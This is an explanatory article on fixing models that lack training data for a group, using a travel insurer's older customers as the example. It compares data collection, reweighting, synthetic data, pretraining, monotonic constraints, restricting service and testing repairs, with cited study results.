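An underwriter can price the 78-year-old woman's trip, but the insurer's model still has no data on customers her age. Improving the model requires adding information about them, and the remedies differ mainly in where it comes from.

| Remedy | What it adds | Does it work if the file has nobody over 65? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting new cases | Facts about real older customers | Yes |
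| Reweighting existing cases | No new facts, only more influence for the older customers in the file | No |
| Synthetic data | The assumptions of whatever program generated it | Only if the generator learned about older people elsewhere |
| Pretraining on wider data | Facts about older people, if the wider data include them | Yes, on the same condition |
| Rules built into the model | An assumption that the engineers choose | Yes, if the assumption is right |
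| Restricting the service | Nothing, because the model stops answering | Yes, but older customers need another route |

### Collecting the missing cases

New cases help most when a group has few, and each further case helps less. Suppose claims by customers over 65 average £150, with a standard deviation of £600 because most people claim nothing and a few have large hospital bills. With n older customers in the file, the typical error in the estimated average is:

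typical error = 600 / √n

The insurer's fuller file has 63 customers over 65, so the error is about £76. Adding 189 customers in that age group would halve the error. Adding another 756 would halve it again, and 3,024 more would halve it a third time.

The same formula helps the insurer decide which customers' records to collect. Adding records for 300 customers over 65 would cut the error for that group by £44. If claims by customers aged 41 to 65 have a standard deviation of £300, adding 300 records to the 5,185 already in the file would cut that group's error by about 12p. Although customers over 65 make only 4% of enquiries, adding their records would still reduce the average error about 30 times as much as adding records for the younger group.

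Customers the insurer refers to an underwriter can supply these records after their trips. But if the underwriter insures only the healthiest, the new data will leave out the customers it turned down, just as a lender's repayment data leaves out the applicants it rejected.

Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, developed a method for making this choice when nobody knows the formula in advance. Engineers train the model on samples of different sizes, measure its error for each group, and fit a curve:

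error = b × n^(−a)

A larger value of *a* means that the error falls faster as data are added. A program then divides the budget among the groups, taking into account the cost of an example from each. The engineers repeat the calculation after each purchase because curves based on small groups are unreliable.

To test the method, Tae and Whang paid online workers 4 cents for each face picture they found. The groups combined sex and race, and the model classified race. Workers needed 105 seconds on average to find a picture of an Indian woman and 68 to find one of a Black man, so the researchers treated pictures of Indian women as about 50% more expensive. Starting from 400 pictures per group, they bought between 158 and 930 more for each group.

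The model's average error score fell only from 0.590 to 0.572, but the average difference between a group's score and the overall score fell by 29%, from 0.097 to 0.069. In a separate comparison, buying equal numbers of examples for every group reduced that difference from 0.091 to 0.081, and the curve-based method to 0.071.

Tae and Whang measured each group's error on 500 additional pictures, more than the 400 that each group started with for training. A company with a real gap won't have that many. *Representation Matters* (2021), which fits similar curves, also reports that its estimates were sometimes very uncertain. If the insurer has no older customers, it cannot draw a curve for them. In Tae and Whang's experience, a few tens of examples are enough for a model to do better than guessing, so a small first batch is a sensible start.

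Some companies sell data meant to fill a known gap. According to Biometric Update's *New facial age estimation training datasets from Unidata capture kids, teens aging*, the data company Unidata offers more than 26,000 pictures of over 2,500 people aged 7 to 21. That is about ten pictures per person, so the set has less variety than pictures of 26,000 different people would. The article includes no test of whether the pictures improve age checks.

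### Reweighting existing cases

Reweighting corrects for covariate shift by weighting each training record by its group's share of the enquiries the deployed system receives, divided by that group's share of the training data.

People over 65 make 4% of enquiries but make up 0.63% of the fuller file, so each gets a weight of 6.35 and everyone else gets 0.97. The 63 older customers then count as much as 400 would without weighting.

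In this made-up example, the insurer fits a straight line to its records. To keep the arithmetic simple, every customer is 20, 50 or 80 years old, in the same proportions as the file's three age groups.

| Age | True expected cost | Prediction without weights | Prediction with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | £20 | £19 | £14 |
| 50 | £40 | £42 | £50 |
| 80 | £150 | £65 | £86 |

The weights bring the prediction for 80-year-olds closer to the truth and make the other two predictions worse. A straight line cannot pass through all three costs, so the weights only change whose errors count most. A model flexible enough to fit each age separately would predict £150 with or without the weights.

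Real claims are noisy, and a high weight also magnifies bad luck. If one of the 63 older customers had a hospital bill of £6,300, it would raise the average claim in the file by 63p without weights and by £4 with them. Statisticians summarise this cost as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The insurer's 10,000 weighted records estimate an overall average with roughly the same precision as 8,460 equally weighted ones. If the file had only six older customers, each would need a weight of 67, and the effective sample size would fall to about 2,790. The original file has no older customers, so the weight is undefined.

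### Synthetic records, voices and faces

A simple way to produce more records of a rare group is to interpolate between existing ones. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) describes SMOTE, a standard method of this kind. Given two customers aged 67 and 73 with claims of £100 and £200, SMOTE might produce a record for a 70-year-old with claims of £150. It cannot produce a record for anyone older than the oldest customer in the existing records.

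Generative models can produce more varied examples, but they usually copy the gaps in their own training data. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out that a generator that accurately reproduces its training data also reproduces any underrepresentation in it. Some generators add gaps of their own. *MedEqualizer* (2025) compared three generators on the MIMIC-III hospital records. One produced far too few white patients who survived, especially older women, while the other two produced about enough of them or too many.

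In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) cloned children's voices from clips of about four seconds. They generated speech in those voices using sentences from children's transcripts, then fine-tuned a small version of Whisper on it. Their main test used speech from 15 other children, aged 7 to 12, telling stories from pictures.

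| Further training | Word error rate, real children | Word error rate, cloned voices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 7.7% |
| Cloned voices, story sentences | 16.4% | 2.1% |
| 9.5 hours of real story recordings | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Both of these together | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| Cloned voices and sentences from science lessons | 26.5% | 5.7% |

The cloned story recordings produced about 31% of the improvement that real recordings did, and adding them to the real recordings made no clear difference. A developer who tested only on cloned voices would have reported an error rate of 2.1% for a system that got 16.4% of real children's words wrong.

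Training on cloned voices of children in science lessons left the model worse at stories than it was without further training. The researchers swapped voices and wording to separate their effects. Lesson voices speaking story sentences gave an error rate of 17.7%, compared with 24.5% for story voices speaking lesson sentences. Much of the gain in the main test may therefore have come from learning the stories' vocabulary. The number of voices also made little difference to the stories, with an error rate of 17.4% for five voices and 17.0% for 80.

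Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Elderly-Contextual Data Augmentation via Speech Synthesis for Elderly ASR*, used a similar method for speakers aged 70 and over. GPT-5 rewrote real transcripts as sentences an older person might use, and a speech program read them aloud in the voices of up to eight older people. For the largest version of Whisper, the word error rate fell from 4.1% to about 2.1% in English, and from 11.6% to between 4.8% and 6.1% in Korean, depending on the set-up. The English test had only 299 recordings, and the paper doesn't state whether its speakers also appeared in the training data.

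The rewritten sentences show how a generator's assumptions enter the data. GPT-5 turned "We speak of them only to children" into ten different sentences, all about grandchildren, and sometimes began with "Back in my day". A 78-year-old woman phoning an insurer is more likely to need the words "excess" and "pre-existing condition".

With generated faces, the age label may also be wrong. *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?* (2025) asked image generators for portraits of people of particular ages and checked the results with age-estimation software. The software tracked the ages of real people fairly consistently but gave erratic results for the generated portraits, with larger errors at 60 and over. Part of the error may come from the software. But if a portrait labelled 78 looks 65, training on it teaches the model the wrong age for that face.

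Generated faces did help with a different task, recognising the same child months or years later. Hossain and Schuckers (2026), in *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data*, tested this on real children absent from the training data of both the recogniser and the face generator. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where false matches and false rejections are equally common. For photographs taken three years apart, it was 2.49% for the original model, 1.83% after further training on real faces alone, and 0.98% after further training on real faces and 3,500 generated ones.

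Hossain and Schuckers suggest that the generated faces showed the model more of the ways one child's face can change. However, they had discarded every generated face that closely resembled a real one from the training data, so it isn't clear how the remaining faces could show the same child at another age.

The order of training can matter as much as the amount of synthetic data. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, generated 40,000 chest-scan images, with equal numbers for each combination of sex, age band and diagnosis, and used them to train a model that detects COVID-19. Mixing them with only 500 real images harmed performance. Training on the generated images first and then on 585 real ones worked much better. The worst-served group scored 0.52, compared with 0.17 for a model trained on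 all 58,499 real images, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

This result doesn't show that a generator can fill an empty age band, because Ibrahim and colleagues' generator had learned from 62,829 other real images covering the same bands. From the paper's description, those images also seem to overlap with the test set, which would make the improvement look larger than it is. The generator also had weak control over age. A separate classifier recognised the requested age band in only 33% to 37% of the generated images, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five bands.

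Engineers can also alter real pictures, for example by rotating or recolouring them, but this doesn't make a 60-year-old face look 78. Cao, Berend and colleagues (2020), in *Fair and accurate age prediction using distribution aware data curation and augmentation*, found that some altered pictures made age estimates worse. Most of the harmful ones were very different from the model's training data, so the researchers used an out-of-distribution detector to filter them out. If an age group is missing from the training data, such a filter might also discard realistic pictures of that group, because they would differ from the training data too.

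*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) warns that adding synthetic customers can widen the difference between age groups if the synthetic older customers are less realistic than the younger ones. Only two of the seven methods it examined for generating tables came with any test of fairness between groups.

### Pretraining on wider data

A pretrained model can supply information about a group missing from the fine-tuning data if its earlier training data included that group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, 2025) fine-tuned models on data in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. A model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when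 the fine-tuning data included no images from that source.

The X-ray model had first trained on a random sample of the same collection, which would normally have included older patients. So the result means that fine-tuning need not repeat what earlier training covered, not that a model can do without data on older patients.

Alloula and colleagues attribute the different results to the features the pretrained model calculates. If older and younger patients with the same diagnosis produce similar features, one rule for turning features into a diagnosis works for both. If their features form separate clusters, the model needs examples from each cluster. The researchers proved a version of this for models in which only the last layer changes, and found the expected correlation across four datasets. Neither a group's small share of the pretraining data nor poor results at the start reliably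 predicted that more data would help.

A developer could collect a small sample from the missing group and compare its features with everyone else's before paying for thousands more cases. For the travel insurer, a model pretrained on other companies' claims would help if those companies insured 78-year-olds. A model such as TabPFN was pretrained on artificial tables, so its pretraining data includes no real travellers' claims.

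### Assumptions about the shape of the answer

Engineers can constrain how a model's predictions change with an input. For example, the insurer could require that the predicted cost never fall with age. Software for boosted trees can enforce this during training by rejecting any split that would give older customers a lower prediction than otherwise identical younger ones.

In the earlier pricing example without noise, the expected cost was £64 at age 65 and £92 at 78. The table shows which predictions for a 78-year-old would satisfy three possible assumptions if the model fits the records up to age 65 exactly.

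| Assumption | Possible predictions at 78 |
|---|---|
| Cost never falls with age | £64 or more |
| Cost keeps rising at least as fast as it does at 65 | £89 or more |
| Cost follows a quadratic formula | £92 |

The rule that cost never falls would exclude the Gaussian process's prediction of £43. The decision tree's flat prediction of £64 satisfies the rule, so the insurer would still undercharge by £28. The stronger assumptions give more accurate predictions here because they happen to be true. If costs instead levelled off at 65, requiring them to keep rising would make the prediction at least £24 too high.

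A wrong assumption can also distort predictions at ages with plenty of data. Suppose customers aged 18 to 25 cost £50 on average because they hire mopeds, and an equal number aged 26 to 40 cost £30. A model that minimises squared error but cannot let predicted cost fall with age would predict £40 for both groups. The engineers could apply the rule only above 65, but then they couldn't use the original file to check whether it was right.

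The insurer could better justify a shape taken from outside data. If another company's claims were 45% higher at age 78 than at 65, the insurer could multiply its own £64 by 1.45 and predict £93. This assumes that costs rise with age in the same way for both companies' customers.

None of these rules would help if earlier code had already changed 78 to 65. They also work much better for ordered inputs such as age than for photographs or speech, where no single pixel or sound has a simple relation to the answer.

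### Restricting the service to the tested range

If the insurer can't get reliable information about older customers, it can let the model quote only for ages 18 to 65. This prevents the wrong quotes but doesn't close the gap. It also means that the 400 older customers who enquire each month can't get a quote from the model, including those it would have quoted correctly.

Those customers wait longer for a price if the insurer refers them, and get no price if the website turns them away. Turning them away also means the insurer never obtains the claims records it would need to extend the range later.

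The usual alternative to estimating a customer's age from their face is to check an identity document. One of the seven businesses interviewed for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology study rejected face-based estimation because it was too inaccurate for young-looking adults, and checks documents instead. Document checks exclude people who have no formal identification, which is a particularly relevant problem in the UK, according to the study.

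A restriction by age also requires knowing the customer's age. The insurer can ask for it on a form, but face-based software has only its own estimate. If it estimates that a 78-year-old woman is 64, a rule that excludes people with estimates above 65 will not exclude her.

### Testing a repair

The test needs real members of the missing group whose data was not used in the repair, even to clone voices or generate faces. *Facial Age Estimation* (2025) questions whether it is ethical to test age checks on pictures of children who don't exist. The 2.1% error rate on cloned voices is a practical reason not to rely on tests on synthetic data.

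Results should show the direction and size of the errors at each age. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) plots the average difference between estimated and true age in five-year bands. Its model overestimated younger people's ages and underestimated older people's, switching between the two at about 30 to 40. Adding three years to every estimate would therefore reduce the average error for older people but increase it for children.

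The insurer also has to test the repaired assistant on its other customers, because a repair that helps one group can harm another. Shufti's update made age estimates better for older adults but much worse for children. In the constructed insurer example, the repair cuts the assistant's error rate for customers over 65 from 50% to 20% but raises it for younger customers from 5% to 7%.

| Version | Errors, over 65 (400 enquiries) | Errors, 18–65 (9,600 enquiries) | All errors |
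|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 200 | 480 | 680 |
| Repaired | 80 | 672 | 752 |

The repair prevents 120 errors but causes 192. A small test could easily miss the harm. Among 300 younger customers, errors would rise only from about 15 to 21, which could be chance. Among 3,000, they would rise from about 150 to 210, an increase almost certainly too large to be chance. Running both versions on the same enquiries makes the comparison more precise.

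If the harm to younger customers is real, the insurer can use the repaired version for customers over 65 and the old one for everyone else. That would leave 560 errors, fewer than either version makes alone. A face-based age check can't divide its users as reliably, because it would have to estimate their ages before choosing a version.
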